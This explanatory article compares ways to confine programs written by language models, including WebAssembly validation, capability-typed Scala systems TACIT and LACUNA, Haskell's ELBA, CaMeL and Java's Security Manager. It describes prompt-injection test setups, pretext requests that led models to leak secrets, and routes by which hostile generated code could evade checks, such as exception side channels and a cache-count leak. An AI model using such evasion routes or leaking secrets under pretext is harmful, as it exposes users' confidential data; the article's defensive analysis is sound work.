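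Starting the environment for a short program can take longer than running the program. Agrawal estimates that a container takes a few seconds to start, while an isolate, a lightweight environment inside a JavaScript engine, takes about a millisecond. These are a speaker's approximations, not benchmark results. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable for a monthly report, but Agrawal rules out containers for a plugin that has to respond to every request in under a millisecond. Each container also uses memory and processor time until the host shuts it down.

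An LFI sandbox reserves 4 GiB of addresses but takes up physical memory only for the parts the program uses. A process on a typical ARM64 machine has $2^{48}$ addresses, enough for $2^{48}/2^{32} = 65{,}536$ such regions. Because the sandboxes share one process, leaks through speculative execution are a greater concern.

Virtual machines run code somewhat slower because the second layer of page tables slows some memory accesses. In practice, the operator is often already renting a virtual machine, and running another inside it may be slower or impossible. The Google Cloud machine in Yedidia's tests does not support nested virtual machines.

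### What the boundary cannot express

Suppose the payroll company serves many client firms and keeps all their records in one database. A generated program should read only one client's rows. A container can block or allow the program's connection to the database, but it can't limit which rows the program reads, because it handles every query as bytes sent over the network. If the container holds the database password, the program can read that too.

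Agrawal's solution is to keep the password outside the container and give the program a query function restricted to the current user. Trusted code behind that function selects which rows to return. The container is still needed to stop the program from bypassing the function. LFI's runtime could provide the same function to machine code.

The host can sometimes avoid the problem by copying only one client's rows into the sandbox before the program starts, so that no query can reach the other rows. This works if the host knows in advance which rows the program needs. It does not help with the original payroll task, because the program needs every salary to compute the total.

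Native isolation also gives all the code in a sandbox the same memory access. If the generated program uses a library that holds a password for the company's bank, the program can search the shared memory for the password, even if the library has no function that reveals it. The host can put the library in its own sandbox, and in LFI a call from one sandbox to another takes only 17 or 18 nanoseconds. But someone has to decide where to divide the program, and if the generator delivers a single block of machine code, the program's parts are already mixed together.

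## Compiling to WebAssembly

A host will run a WebAssembly program only if it declares where its functions begin, what arguments they take and what they call, none of which machine code has to specify. WebAssembly's designers made the format for web browsers, which they assumed would download code from strangers. *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Haas, Rossberg and colleagues, 2017) describes how a browser can check such code quickly, translate it into machine code and run it in the same process that holds the browser's own data.

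The generator can write the payroll program in C or Rust, and a compiler will turn it into a WebAssembly *module*, the unit that a host loads. As in LFI, the compiler need not be trustworthy, because the host checks the module.

### Checking a function in one pass

WebAssembly instructions take their inputs from an *operand stack* and put their results on top of it. The first version had four types of value: 32-bit and 64-bit integers, and 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point numbers. A 32-bit integer has the type `i32`, and the instruction `i32.add` removes two of them from the stack and puts their sum on top.

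Suppose the payroll is already in the module's memory, and each record holds a name in its first 32 bytes and the salary right after it. This function takes the address of a record and adds the salary to a running total, which the module keeps in a global variable:

```
(func $add_salary (param $record i32)
  global.get $total
  local.get $record
  i32.load offset=32
  i32.add
  global.set $total)
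```

The checker reads the five instructions from top to bottom. It ignores the values and keeps track only of their types:

| Instruction | Takes | Leaves | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | empty |
| `global.get $total` | nothing | `i32` | `i32` |
| `local.get $record` | nothing | `i32` | `i32 i32` |
| `i32.load offset=32` | `i32`, an address | `i32`, the salary | `i32 i32` |
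| `i32.add` | `i32 i32` | `i32` | `i32` |
| `global.set $total` | `i32` | nothing | empty |

The function declares no result, so the stack must be empty at the end, and it is. The checker also confirms that the module has a memory, that both variables exist with type `i32`, and that the module declares the total as mutable.

If the generator leaves out the second instruction, the load uses the running total as an address, and `i32.add` has only one operand instead of two, so the checker rejects the function. The checker accepts the function if the third instruction is missing, even though the function then adds the record's address to the total, because an address and a salary are both 32-bit integers.

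Branches are the usual reason code is slow to check, because a checker has to work out every route execution can take to an instruction. WebAssembly has no instruction that jumps to an address. Its code sits inside nested constructs called `block`, `loop` and `if`, and a branch can only target a construct that encloses it. Branching to a `block` continues after its end, and branching to a `loop` starts it again. To add up 500 records, the program calls `$add_salary` inside a loop and branches back while records remain.

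Each construct declares the types it takes from the stack and leaves on it. When the checker reaches a branch, it compares the current stack with the declaration, so it never has to go back to earlier code. Haas and colleagues measured validation at 75 to 150 MiB per second on a single thread. WebAssembly has no way to express a jump into the middle of an instruction, which Native Client had to prevent by aligning code.

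### Calls

A direct call identifies a function by its number, and the checker verifies the argument types in advance. The engine, the software that compiles and runs the module, keeps return addresses outside the program's memory, so the payroll program cannot overwrite them.

Programs sometimes choose a function while running, for example one of several pay rules. A machine-code program would store the function's address, but a WebAssembly program stores an index into a *table* of functions, and the instruction `call_indirect` specifies the type the function must have. If slot 0 holds `$add_salary`, which takes one integer and returns nothing, and slot 1 holds a function that takes two integers and returns one, then a call specifying the first type succeeds with index 0 and traps with index 1. An index past the end of the table also traps. The check does not distinguish between functions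 of the same type.

Rossberg (2025), one of the language's designers, announced WebAssembly 3.0 in September 2025. It adds function references whose exact type is known before the program runs, so calls through them need no type check at run time.

### Keeping accesses in bounds

A module's main storage is its *linear memory*, an array of bytes with addresses starting at 0. The code, the call stack and the engine's own data are stored outside this array, and no load or store can reach them as long as the engine enforces the array's bounds.

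Each load or store takes an index $k$ from the operand stack and adds a constant offset $o$ from the instruction itself. If the access is $w$ bytes wide and the memory currently has $m$ bytes, the engine must allow it only when

$$k + o + w \le m$$

Memory comes in pages of 64 KiB, so a module with one page has 65,536 bytes. If `$add_salary` receives the address 65,500, it reads the salary from the last four bytes of memory, because the salary is at offset 32 from that address and $65{,}500 + 32 + 4 = 65{,}536$. The address 65,501 causes a trap.

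A hostile program could try an index so large that the addition overflows. The index 4,294,967,264 is $2^{32} - 32$, and adding 32 gives $2^{32}$, which becomes 0 if the bounds check keeps only 32 bits. WebAssembly prevents this by defining the sum as a 33-bit number, so the access is out of bounds.

The simplest way to enforce the rule is to insert a test before every access. Since $o$ and $w$ are known in advance, the compiler can make the test fast by computing $m - o - w$ once and writing the result into the machine code. The test then only compares $k$ with that number. Haas and colleagues describe engines patching the number whenever the memory grows.

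On a 64-bit processor, the engine can omit the test altogether. The largest index and the largest offset are both $2^{32} - 1$, so no access can start beyond

$$(2^{32} - 1) + (2^{32} - 1) = 2^{33} - 2$$

This is just under 8 GiB ($2^{33}$ bytes). The engine reserves that range of addresses, puts the real memory at its start and marks the rest inaccessible. An overrun lands in this *guard region*, where the processor raises a fault that the engine turns into a trap. An eight-byte access at the highest address would extend six bytes past 8 GiB, so an engine can reserve slightly more to cover it.

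The guard region takes up addresses but no physical memory. A process with $2^{48}$ addresses has room for at most 32,768 ranges of 8 GiB, half the number of LFI sandboxes that would fit. In return, an access outside the memory stops the program, whereas LFI's masking redirects it to another address inside the sandbox.

The arithmetic depends on 32-bit indexes. WebAssembly 3.0 also allows memories with 64-bit indexes, and engines can't reserve an address range long enough to cover them, so they need bounds checks again. A program that adds up 500 salaries doesn't need such a memory, and its host can refuse modules that declare one.

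### No effect without an import

WebAssembly has no instruction that opens a file, contacts another computer or reads a clock. A module that needs something from outside has to list it as an *import*, with a name and a type:

```
(import "payroll" "next_salary" (func (result i32)))
```

If the module also imports a function named `open_socket` and the host does not provide it, instantiation fails before any of the program runs. A system-call filter instead starts with the hundreds of calls a kernel provides and blocks some of them.

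Imports are also nearly the only way for the program to get information about its surroundings. Haas and colleagues list two exceptions. The exact bits of a NaN, the floating-point value that stands for an undefined result, can differ between processors, and a request for more memory may succeed on one machine and fail on another. Version 3.0 defines an optional deterministic profile that makes the NaN bits the same on every processor. If the payroll program's memory has a fixed size and its imports behave identically each time, an auditor can repeat a run under that profile and get the same answer.

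### Speed against native code

In 2017, Haas and colleagues compared WebAssembly with native code on 24 small numerical programs from the PolyBenchC suite. They used the engines in Chrome and Firefox on a workstation with 2.6 GHz Intel Xeon processors. Seven programs ran within 10% of native speed, and nearly all took less than twice as long as native code. The WebAssembly code was also smaller, at 85.3% of the size of the machine code on average.

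These figures are out of date, because the compilers in both browsers have changed in the nine years since, and WebAssembly has gained vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. The figures also can't be used to compare WebAssembly's speed with LFI's, because Yedidia used larger programs from a different suite. An operator choosing between the two for heavy computation would have to time the same workload on current versions of both.

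Engines also take time to start. In the 2017 tests, Chrome's took 18 milliseconds and Firefox's took 30, far longer than it takes to add 500 numbers. A host that keeps its engine running waits for this only once. Firefox reduced the delay further by using two compilers. One validated the program and produced machine code in a single pass so that the program could start, while the other prepared a faster version in the background.

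### Proofs about the language

WebAssembly's designers specified the whole language in mathematical rules, which makes it possible to prove theorems about every valid module. Haas and colleagues stated the progress and preservation lemmas, which together imply that a valid program runs forever, traps, or finishes with values of the declared types. The lemmas also imply that the program touches no memory except what its module defines or imports, and that it cannot reach another module's variables unless that module exports them.

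*Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (Watt, 2018) moved the proof from paper to Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step by machine. The proof took about 11,000 lines, about 700 of them for the specification itself. Watt could not complete it until several errors in the official specification were corrected, some of which had made the type system unsound.

Watt's slides on the project, *Mechanising WebAssembly*, describe two errors in the draft. Its progress property, as written, had a trivial counterexample. The draft also mishandled traps (runtime failures) inside nested code. Its rules use temporary markers to record which blocks and calls are active, and a trap did not always pass outwards through these markers. If no rule carries a trap out of a block, execution is stuck, which the progress property is supposed to rule out.

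Watt found another flaw, enough on its own to break soundness, when formalising the connection between a module and its host, which the designers' paper had not done. According to *Type Soundness*, an appendix to the WebAssembly specification, the theorem still holds only if host functions respect certain limits, such as never shrinking a module's memory. If a host function did shrink it, compiled code that still contained the old size could read or write bytes that no longer belonged to the module.

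Soundness covers one program at a time, but an operator may want to run a trusted module next to a hostile one. *Iris-Wasm* (Rao, Georges and colleagues, 2023) provides a logic for proving a module correct even when it calls unknown code or unknown code calls it. It also proves a robust safety theorem for WebAssembly 1.0. According to the ICFP/SPLASH (2025) conference abstract, adversarial code can affect other modules only through the functions those modules explicitly export.

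The Iris Project illustrates this with a module that manages stacks of data for its clients, none of which should be able to disturb another's stacks. In the payroll case, the trusted module could keep the running total and export two functions, one that adds a salary and one that returns the total. A hostile module could call the first function to add a false salary of a million, but it could not set the total directly. Someone still has to prove by hand that the trusted module handles its total correctly, while the hostile module needs no proof and only has to pass validation. If the trusted module also exported its memory, everything stored there would lose this protection.

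### How far the proofs reach in WebAssembly 3.0

WebAssembly 3.0 is much larger than the language Watt verified. It adds 64-bit memories, multiple memories, exceptions, and a second kind of storage that the engine garbage-collects. The specification's appendix extends the soundness theorem to these features, but machine-checked proofs have been slower to cover them.

One reason was that researchers had to copy each new rule into a proof assistant by hand. *SpecTec has been adopted* (Rossberg, 2025) describes SpecTec, a tool that removes much of this work. It takes rules written once in a special notation and generates the published document, a runnable interpreter and definitions for the proof assistant Rocq. An evaluation in *Bringing the WebAssembly standard up to speed with SpecTec* (2024) found ten errors in five proposals that were ready for the next version.

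By March 2025, researchers had used the generated definitions to prove soundness for the features of version 1.0. Imperial College London has since reported such proofs for 1.0 and 2.0, but not for 3.0. Other groups work on individual additions. For example, *Iris-WasmFX* (Legoupil, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) formalises a proposal that lets a program pause one computation and continue another.

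An operator who expects an adversarial generator can use this as a reason to reject modules that need features beyond WebAssembly 2.0. The payroll program would lose nothing under that rule. Even then, the proofs cover the language's rules, and an engine can break the guarantee by compiling a valid module incorrectly. Flaws found in 2026 in Wasmtime, an engine used outside browsers, drew renewed attention to this risk.

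### What a valid module can still do

The bounds rule protects everything outside the linear memory. Inside it, a C program compiled to WebAssembly can still have many of the errors it could have in machine code. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that such a program can "make a mess of the data in its own memory".

Each payroll record in the earlier example has 32 bytes for the name, followed by four for the salary. If the program copies a 36-letter name without checking its length, the last four letters overwrite the salary. If those letters are all capital A's, the salary, read as an integer, becomes 1,094,795,585. All these writes are inside the linear memory, so the program doesn't trap and returns a wrong total.

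The C program may be less safe in WebAssembly than it was natively if it follows a null pointer. An ordinary process usually leaves address 0 inaccessible, so the program crashes. In WebAssembly, address 0 is part of the memory, so the same mistake reads or changes whatever is stored there.

Corruption can also redirect calls. C programs often store function pointers, which the compiler represents as table indexes in linear memory. A long name could overwrite such an index. Suppose the original index refers to a function that prints the total, and the new one refers to a function that prints a whole record. If both functions take one address, the type check in `call_indirect` passes and the program prints the record.

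This matters mostly when a careless generator writes a program that takes input from someone hostile. A hostile generator does not need to corrupt its program's memory to reveal the director's salary, because it can write a program that returns it. But an employee who can enter an overlong name might take control of a program that an honest model wrote. Version 3.0 adds a partial defence by letting compilers put a module's private data in a second memory that ordinary loads and stores do not touch. Compiling from a memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of these errors.

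Neither measure restricts what the program does with its imports. Suppose the host offers a function that emails part of the memory to the finance department, given an address and a length. The intended call sends the four bytes that hold the total. A call that sends the whole payroll, starting at the address of the first record, has the same type, so the checker accepts it too. W3C also leaves the host to deal with hardware side channels, such as timing.

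Validation can check even less when the generator's program is not itself WebAssembly. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes running model-written Python in Pyodide, a version of the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. The code runs in the user's browser instead of on the company's server, which keeps a malicious program away from the server and the user's files. The same setup can download Python packages over the network, so a program that has the salaries may also be able to send them out. The browser validates the interpreter, which is the same for every task, but not the Python program, which is only data in the interpreter's memory.

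## Requiring source code in a typed language that tracks capabilities

WebAssembly's checker cannot distinguish a call that emails the payroll total from one that emails the whole file, because both pass a memory address and a length. Types in Scala and Haskell can carry more information, including which resources a function can use. If the generator must write in such a language, the host can reject a program that combines a secret with a way to send it out.

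Odersky and colleagues argue that a sandbox cannot stop a program from leaking data through actions it is permitted to take. If the payroll program may both read the payroll file and print progress messages to the model's conversation, it can leak payroll data by including it in those messages.

### Capture sets in Scala

An experimental feature of Scala 3 called *capture checking* adds a *capture set* to types. The set lists the capabilities that a value of that type may hold. If `log` is a capability for writing to a log file, a function from strings to integers can have any of these types:

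- `String -> Int` is the type of a *pure* function, which holds no capabilities.
- `String ->{log} Int` allows the function to hold `log` and nothing else.
- `String => Int` allows it to hold any capability.

The compiler infers the set from the function's body. If the body writes to `log` and then returns the length of the string, the function gets the second type. The program can use a pure function where the second type is expected, because holding fewer capabilities does no harm, but it cannot use a function of the second type where a pure one is expected. The set can include capabilities the function never uses, such as `log` when it appears only in a branch that never runs.

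Older capability systems control which code receives a capability, but they do not record in a function's type which capabilities the function already holds. Scala does record this, so it can require one part of a program to be pure while the rest reads files and prints messages.

Capture sets also limit how long a program can keep a capability. TACIT's function `requestFileSystem` opens one directory, passes the program a capability `fs` for it, and withdraws the capability when the program's block of code ends. A program might try to keep its access by returning a function to call later:

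```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/payroll") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("payroll.csv").read()
}
```

The returned function has `fs` in its capture set. Since `fs` exists only inside the block, no type outside the block can refer to it, so the compiler rejects the program. The file name is only text, so TACIT's library must check at run time that the path lies inside the directory.

### Following a classified value through the checker

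TACIT protects secrets with a wrapper type called `Classified`. The operator marks certain folders as classified, and a program that reads a file from one of them gets a `Classified[String]` instead of a string. Unwrapping it takes a special capability that the generated program does not have. The program can still compute with the hidden text by passing a function to `map`, which applies the function and wraps the result:

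```scala
def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

Here `T` is the type of the hidden value and `U` is the type of the result. The thin arrow means that `op` must be pure.

Suppose `payroll` is a `Classified[String]`, and the generated program has defined a pure function `sumSalaries` that takes the file's text and returns the total. The compiler accepts this line:

```scala
val total = payroll.map { text => sumSalaries(text) }
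```

The compiler determines from the type of `payroll` that `map` needs a function of type `String -> U`, with an empty capture set. The function in braces uses only `text`, a plain string, and `sumSalaries`, which holds no capabilities, so the function has type `String -> Int`. This matches, so `total` has type `Classified[Int]`.

Now suppose the program also tries to print the file:

```scala
val total = payroll.map { text =>
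  println(text)
  sumSalaries(text)
}
```

In TACIT, `println` requires a capability for output, which Scala supplies automatically. If that capability is named `io`, a function from `String` to `Int` that calls `println` has the type `String ->{io} Int`. If the program passes this function where one that captures no capabilities is required, the compiler reports that `io` cannot flow into an empty capture set, and none of the program runs. An agent in TACIT's tests got this error when its program tried to print a GitHub key from inside `map`.

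Opening a file or a network connection inside `map` fails for the same reason. The program also cannot use a salary to choose between two visible actions outside `map`, because an `if` needs an ordinary value and the salary is still wrapped.

Exceptions could get around this. A function could divide by zero only if the director earns more than 150,000, so a crash would reveal that the salary is above that amount. The compiler cannot rule out every exception, because running out of memory also causes one. TACIT therefore catches exceptions at run time and turns them into failure values, which the library can wrap like any other result.

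When the program prints `total`, TACIT still shows the number on the user's terminal but sends the model only the text `Classified(****)`. If the model needs the real number for its next step, the host has to provide a function that releases it, and a malicious program can again substitute the director's salary. Odersky and colleagues leave this kind of controlled release to future work.

Some tasks, such as summarising a confidential contract, require a language model to read the secret text. TACIT lets the program send a classified string to a second, local model that the operator trusts, and the model's answer is also classified.

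### Safe mode

Full Scala includes features that defeat capture checking. With a type cast, a program can make the compiler treat a function that prints as a pure one. TACIT therefore compiles generated code in *safe mode*, a compiler setting with six restrictions:

1. The program may not use unchecked type casts or pattern matches.
2. It may not use the library module `caps.unsafe`, which contains deliberate exceptions to capture checking.
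3. It may not use `@unchecked` annotations, which turn off some of the compiler's checks.
4. It may not use reflection, which finds and calls code by name at run time, where the compiler cannot follow.
5. The compiler must check captures and null values, and must track every change to stored data.
6. The program may use global objects and functions only if their own implementation is safe.

Without the fifth restriction, a function passed to `map` could easily leak the payroll by copying it into a variable outside the function, which the program could then print.

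The sixth applies to libraries. A program can call a library whose developers compiled it in safe mode or marked it `@assumeSafe`. This annotation exempts the library's code from the restrictions and leaves its author responsible for checking it. Generated programs cannot use the annotation, according to VirtusLab, a software consultancy. Safe mode was available only in nightly builds, the compiler's unreleased development versions, when VirtusLab described it in spring 2026.

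### How TACIT performed

Odersky and his co-authors tested TACIT on a sample software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. The injections included instructions in code comments, fake error messages and ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files. In another 11 trials, the user was the attacker. The user asked for secrets outright in five of these and used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency, in the other six.

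Each trial ran once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with the secrets as ordinary strings. These are the shares of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output:

| Model | Secrets | 120 injection trials | 11 malicious requests | All 131 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | classified | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ordinary strings | 100% | 81.8% | 98.5% |
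| MiniMax M2.5 | classified | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | ordinary strings | 97.5% | 27.3% | 91.6% |

Most of the difference comes from the 11 malicious requests. Without the wrapper, MiniMax leaked secrets in eight of them and Sonnet in two. The injections succeeded in only three of 120 trials on MiniMax and never on Sonnet, so nearly all of the injection trials would have ended safely even without any types.

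The wrapper did not interfere with legitimate work. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the legitimate trials with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. The researchers suspect that Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper is an artefact of their setup, because the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

The models also performed about as well when they wrote Scala. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models solved between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points more airline and retail tasks by writing Scala than by calling tools in the usual way. Each model attempted each task ten times. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems.

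On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the generated snippets needed a retry, depending on the model and the domain, and one or two retries were usually enough. Many of the errors were unrelated to security. For example, models often used a plain dollar sign in formatted text, where Scala treats it as the start of a variable name. The functions in this benchmark returned ordinary values, so it measures the effect of requiring Scala but not the effect of hiding data from the model.

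### Effect types and labels in Haskell

Standard Haskell doesn't have capture sets, but its types distinguish `Int`, an integer, from `IO Int`, a computation that may have any effect before it produces an integer. `IO` is too broad to confine code, so programmers who use ELBA define narrower effect types.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that compiles bibliographies, in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. They define an effect type `BibIO` whose three operations search DBLP, fetch an entry and append an entry to a file. The host requires a program of type `BibIO ()`, where the empty parentheses mean the program returns no data. Haskell's standard function for writing files belongs to `IO`, so a program that calls it fails the type check.

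Without a further restriction, the program could use the permitted append operation to write an entry the model had made up. The library prevents this with a *hidden constructor*. The append operation accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, and the code that constructs them is private to the library, so a program can get these values only by fetching them from DBLP. It can sort and select the fetched entries, but it cannot alter them or create new ones.

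In a test of 100 bibliography tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or DOI. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of its 1,002 citations wrong. A payroll system could use the same method to ensure that payments go only to account numbers from the company's own records.

A type cast that turned any string into a `Trusted Bib` would bypass the hidden constructor. Safe Haskell, a restricted subset of the language, excludes such casts along with `unsafePerformIO`. Zhou and his co-authors mention in a footnote that operators can turn on Safe Haskell with a compiler flag, but an operator who expects an adversarial generator needs to turn it on.

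ELBA tracks where data goes using LIO, an existing Haskell library that labels data. A label records who may see the data and which sources influenced it. Each running computation has a *current label* that covers everything it has read so far. If a program downloads a page from `phony.com` and then tries to write to the user, LIO stops the write because `phony.com` has influenced the computation. Similarly, reading the payroll would mark the computation as confidential, and LIO would then block writes to a public channel. LIO makes these checks at run time, so a program may have done part of its work before it stops.

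One read could make the rest of a program useless, because the current label stays with the computation. LIO's function `toLabeled` avoids this by running part of the program separately and returning a sealed result with its own label. The main program can pass a sealed message to a sending function without reading it, and the sending function checks the label against the recipient. The sealed result resembles a `Classified` value, but the code that produces it may call tools if the labels permit, whereas a function passed to `map` may have no effects.

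The policies make models complete fewer tasks even when there is no attack. On the 21 ordinary tasks in the Slack part of AgentDojo, four models each completed between 14 and 18 without policies and between 8 and 10 with them. Type errors were a minor problem, since runs needed an average of 0.13 retries and the models used up their retries in only 7 of 2,688 runs.

### Generated code inside a running program

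LACUNA, from the research group that built TACIT, lets a programmer write `agent[Int]("add up the salaries")` wherever a program needs an integer. When execution reaches that point, a model writes Scala code, and the host compiles it as if a programmer had typed it there.

This lets a program generate code after it has opened the secret data. Inside a call to `map`, a trusted local model can read the classified text and write code suited to its contents. The compiler then checks that code against the same purity requirement, so the code cannot send the text anywhere.

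*LACUNA* emphasises that a rejected snippet has no partial effects. In one example, a model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as an integer. Its code does the subtraction correctly but returns a sentence. The compiler rejects the whole snippet and the balance stays at 100, whereas Python would have changed it before the error appeared. This protection covers only errors that the compiler finds, so a snippet that passes the check can still fail halfway.

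LACUNA does not require safe mode. Without it, generated code can use reflection or start external programs without holding a capability, and the paper recommends treating it as ordinary untrusted code.

Models did worse on τ²-bench with LACUNA than with TACIT. With LACUNA, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, compared with 90.0% when it called tools directly. That is a gap of 14 percentage points, although the paper describes the results as "on par". A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% without it, and the compiler rejected 89% of its snippets on telecom tasks. TACIT was tested with other models and on only two of the four task domains, so the results do not show how much of the difference between the two systems is due to LACUNA's design.

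### Comparison with CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tracks data at run time in a custom interpreter. One model writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python before it reads any untrusted data, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts information from that data.

Odersky and colleagues, whose system competes with CaMeL, report that CaMeL's form of Python has no recursive functions and does not let programs define their own functions. Analyzing data flows in advance can take exponential time in a language with full functions. Capture checking avoids that analysis because each function's type declares which capabilities the function holds, so the compiler can check one function at a time. They also argue that CaMeL loses track of a value once it enters the model's conversation as text.

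Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets the model write more code after it has seen some data. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, this made ELBA take about three times as long as CaMeL, but it completed more tasks. With policies on, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 of the 21 Slack tasks, about half as many as ELBA. Without policies, CaMeL completed 13 to 17, almost as many as ELBA.

The developers of TACIT and LACUNA ran the full AgentDojo benchmark with two models from 2025 and copied CaMeL's results from its own paper. The four middle columns give the share of user tasks completed, and each row covers roughly 950 attacks:

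| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
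| o4-mini-high | LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

Odersky and his co-authors consider TACIT's task completion comparable to CaMeL's. That is fair for the banking tasks. But with o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed 28.5 percentage points more of the workspace tasks than TACIT, and with Gemini, CaMeL failed almost all the travel tasks.

The one attack that TACIT did not block was in the travel domain. The user asked the agent to book a hotel whose reviews contained an attacker's recommendation for a second hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word, including the second hotel's name. AgentDojo counted the attack as a success because that name appeared in the output. TACIT's policy allows public reviews to reach the user, and the researchers see the result as a weakness in the scoring, not in the type system. Their explanation is convincing, since the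 attack did not change the booking.

Eight attacks succeeded against LACUNA. The paper acknowledges that its types do not stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability that the task needs. For example, an agent that has to send Slack messages also has the capability to send one to the attacker.

TACIT's good result is due largely to how its developers adapted the benchmark. Emails, web pages and hotel reviews arrive as `Classified` values, whose contents are read only by a second model without tools. The model that writes the code never reads the attacker's text, so the attacks rarely had a chance to make it write malicious code. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the checker would block such code.

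It is also unclear how strictly this version enforced purity. Its instructions warn the model that any side effect inside `map` "also runs immediately", a warning that would be unnecessary if `map` accepted only pure functions.

### Is the guarantee independent of the model?

Odersky and his co-authors say that TACIT guarantees protection regardless of the model. Their 131 trials per model cannot establish this, just as tests cannot prove that a hostile author's program is safe. Even if the trials were a random sample of all attacks, they would only put the leak rate below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. In the trials, the researchers tried to persuade the model to reveal secrets or gave it code that reads them, but they did not test the compiler for flaws. They scored the trials by checking the output for secrets, which could miss a secret in disguised form.

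The claim therefore has to rest on a theorem about every program the checker accepts. Researchers have machine-checked soundness proofs for the type system on which capture checking is based, but Odersky and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody has yet made the argument that safe mode provides the capability safety and purity claimed for it. Even with that argument, the experimental compiler might not implement the rules correctly. LACUNA's developers added about 400 test cases to the compiler's test suite, and all of them pass, but they too cover only a sample of possible programs.

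ELBA has a firmer starting point because LIO has had formal soundness proofs for years, and Zhou and his co-authors proved that Haskell's guarantees also hold for programs that call a model. Their proof still assumes that Haskell enforces the property, which is why Safe Haskell matters so much.

The guarantee also depends on library code that people have checked by hand. TACIT's appendix gives the example of a cache, which stores a function's results so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. Storing a result changes data, which safe mode would normally track, but the cache's author has marked it `@assumeSafe` because callers cannot observe the change. Suppose a later version adds a harmless-looking function that returns the number of stored results. A hostile program could then call the cached function inside `map` with one new input for every thousand dollars of the director's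 salary, then print the number of stored results outside `map`, revealing the approximate salary. The compiler would accept this program because the annotation stops it from tracking the change.

The function that sends text to the trusted model needs similar care. It counts as pure, so programs can call it inside `map`, even though it contacts another service. If that service stored earlier requests, a program could send it a salary from inside `map` and retrieve it outside `map`. The type checker cannot detect this, so the operator has to make sure the service keeps no history.

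The shared part of TACIT's library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the τ²-bench airline and retail domains each needed a few hundred more. A person can review that much code, but they have to consider how a hostile program might combine the functions.

Odersky and his co-authors also exclude three problems from their guarantee. An accepted program can still compute the wrong answer or leak information through its running time. If the host lets it start external commands, those commands run outside Scala, so Scala's type system doesn't check them.

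## Languages whose checks were not built for hostile code

Safe Haskell and Scala's safe mode remove features that a hostile author could misuse. Most languages keep such features because their checks are meant to catch programmers' accidental mistakes. An operator might still prefer a payroll program in Java, Rust, Python or JavaScript because more people can read those languages. Whether these languages can confine the program depends partly on how their developers respond to reports of harmful programs that pass the checks.

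### Java's verifier and Security Manager

A Java compiler produces *bytecode*, instructions for a virtual machine. Before the virtual machine runs bytecode from outside, its verifier checks the types of the values that each instruction takes and produces, much as a WebAssembly host does. It rejects code that uses an integer as a reference to an object, so a program cannot create a reference to data it was never given. But any program can call Java's large standard library by name, so the verifier accepts a payroll program that opens a network connection if the call has the right types.

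Java 1.0 included a *Security Manager*, which library methods called before opening a file or a connection. It blocked the request if it came from an applet, a program that a web browser had downloaded. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), these checks were feasible because the first library had only eight packages. Java 1.2 replaced the division between local and downloaded code with permissions that users granted to particular pieces of code.

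The new version checked the permissions of all the running code that had led to a request. Suppose a payroll program without permission to read files asks the date library for the time in Toronto. The library has to read a time-zone file, but the check would fail because the payroll program is one of the callers, so the library has to assert its own permission to read the file. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) reports that over 1,000 methods had to check permissions and over 1,200 had to assert their own.

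These faults are cases of *incomplete mediation*, because the protection works only if every route to a resource contains a correct check. A hostile program can use any method that omits its check, and a method that asserts its permission too broadly lets any caller use that permission. OpenJDK also found that some permissions allowed a series of individually harmless operations whose combined effect should have required a stronger permission.

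Java's developers deprecated the Security Manager in 2021 and disabled it in JDK 24, released in March 2025. They did so mainly because it was little used and took a lot of work to maintain, not because of a single fatal flaw. Browsers had stopped running applets, and few other applications turned the Security Manager on. A developer who wanted to restrict only file reading had to list permissions for everything else the application did. Mullan and Buckley report that most applications that enabled it granted every permission.

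In JDK 24, Java will not start if someone tries to enable the Security Manager. Mullan and Buckley recommend containers, hypervisors or operating-system filters instead. They also planned to delete the tests for old sandbox escapes, because "the concept of a sandbox will no longer exist". A Java payroll program can now open any file that the operating system lets its process open. Older releases still include the Security Manager, but an operator who uses one to contain untrusted code depends on a feature that Java's maintainers are removing.

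### What safe Rust leaves open

Rust's compiler prevents memory errors by tracking which part of a program owns each piece of data and which parts may change it. It relaxes some of these checks inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer takes responsibility for memory safety. An operator can reject generated code that contains the keyword, but safe code can still open files and network connections through Rust's standard library.

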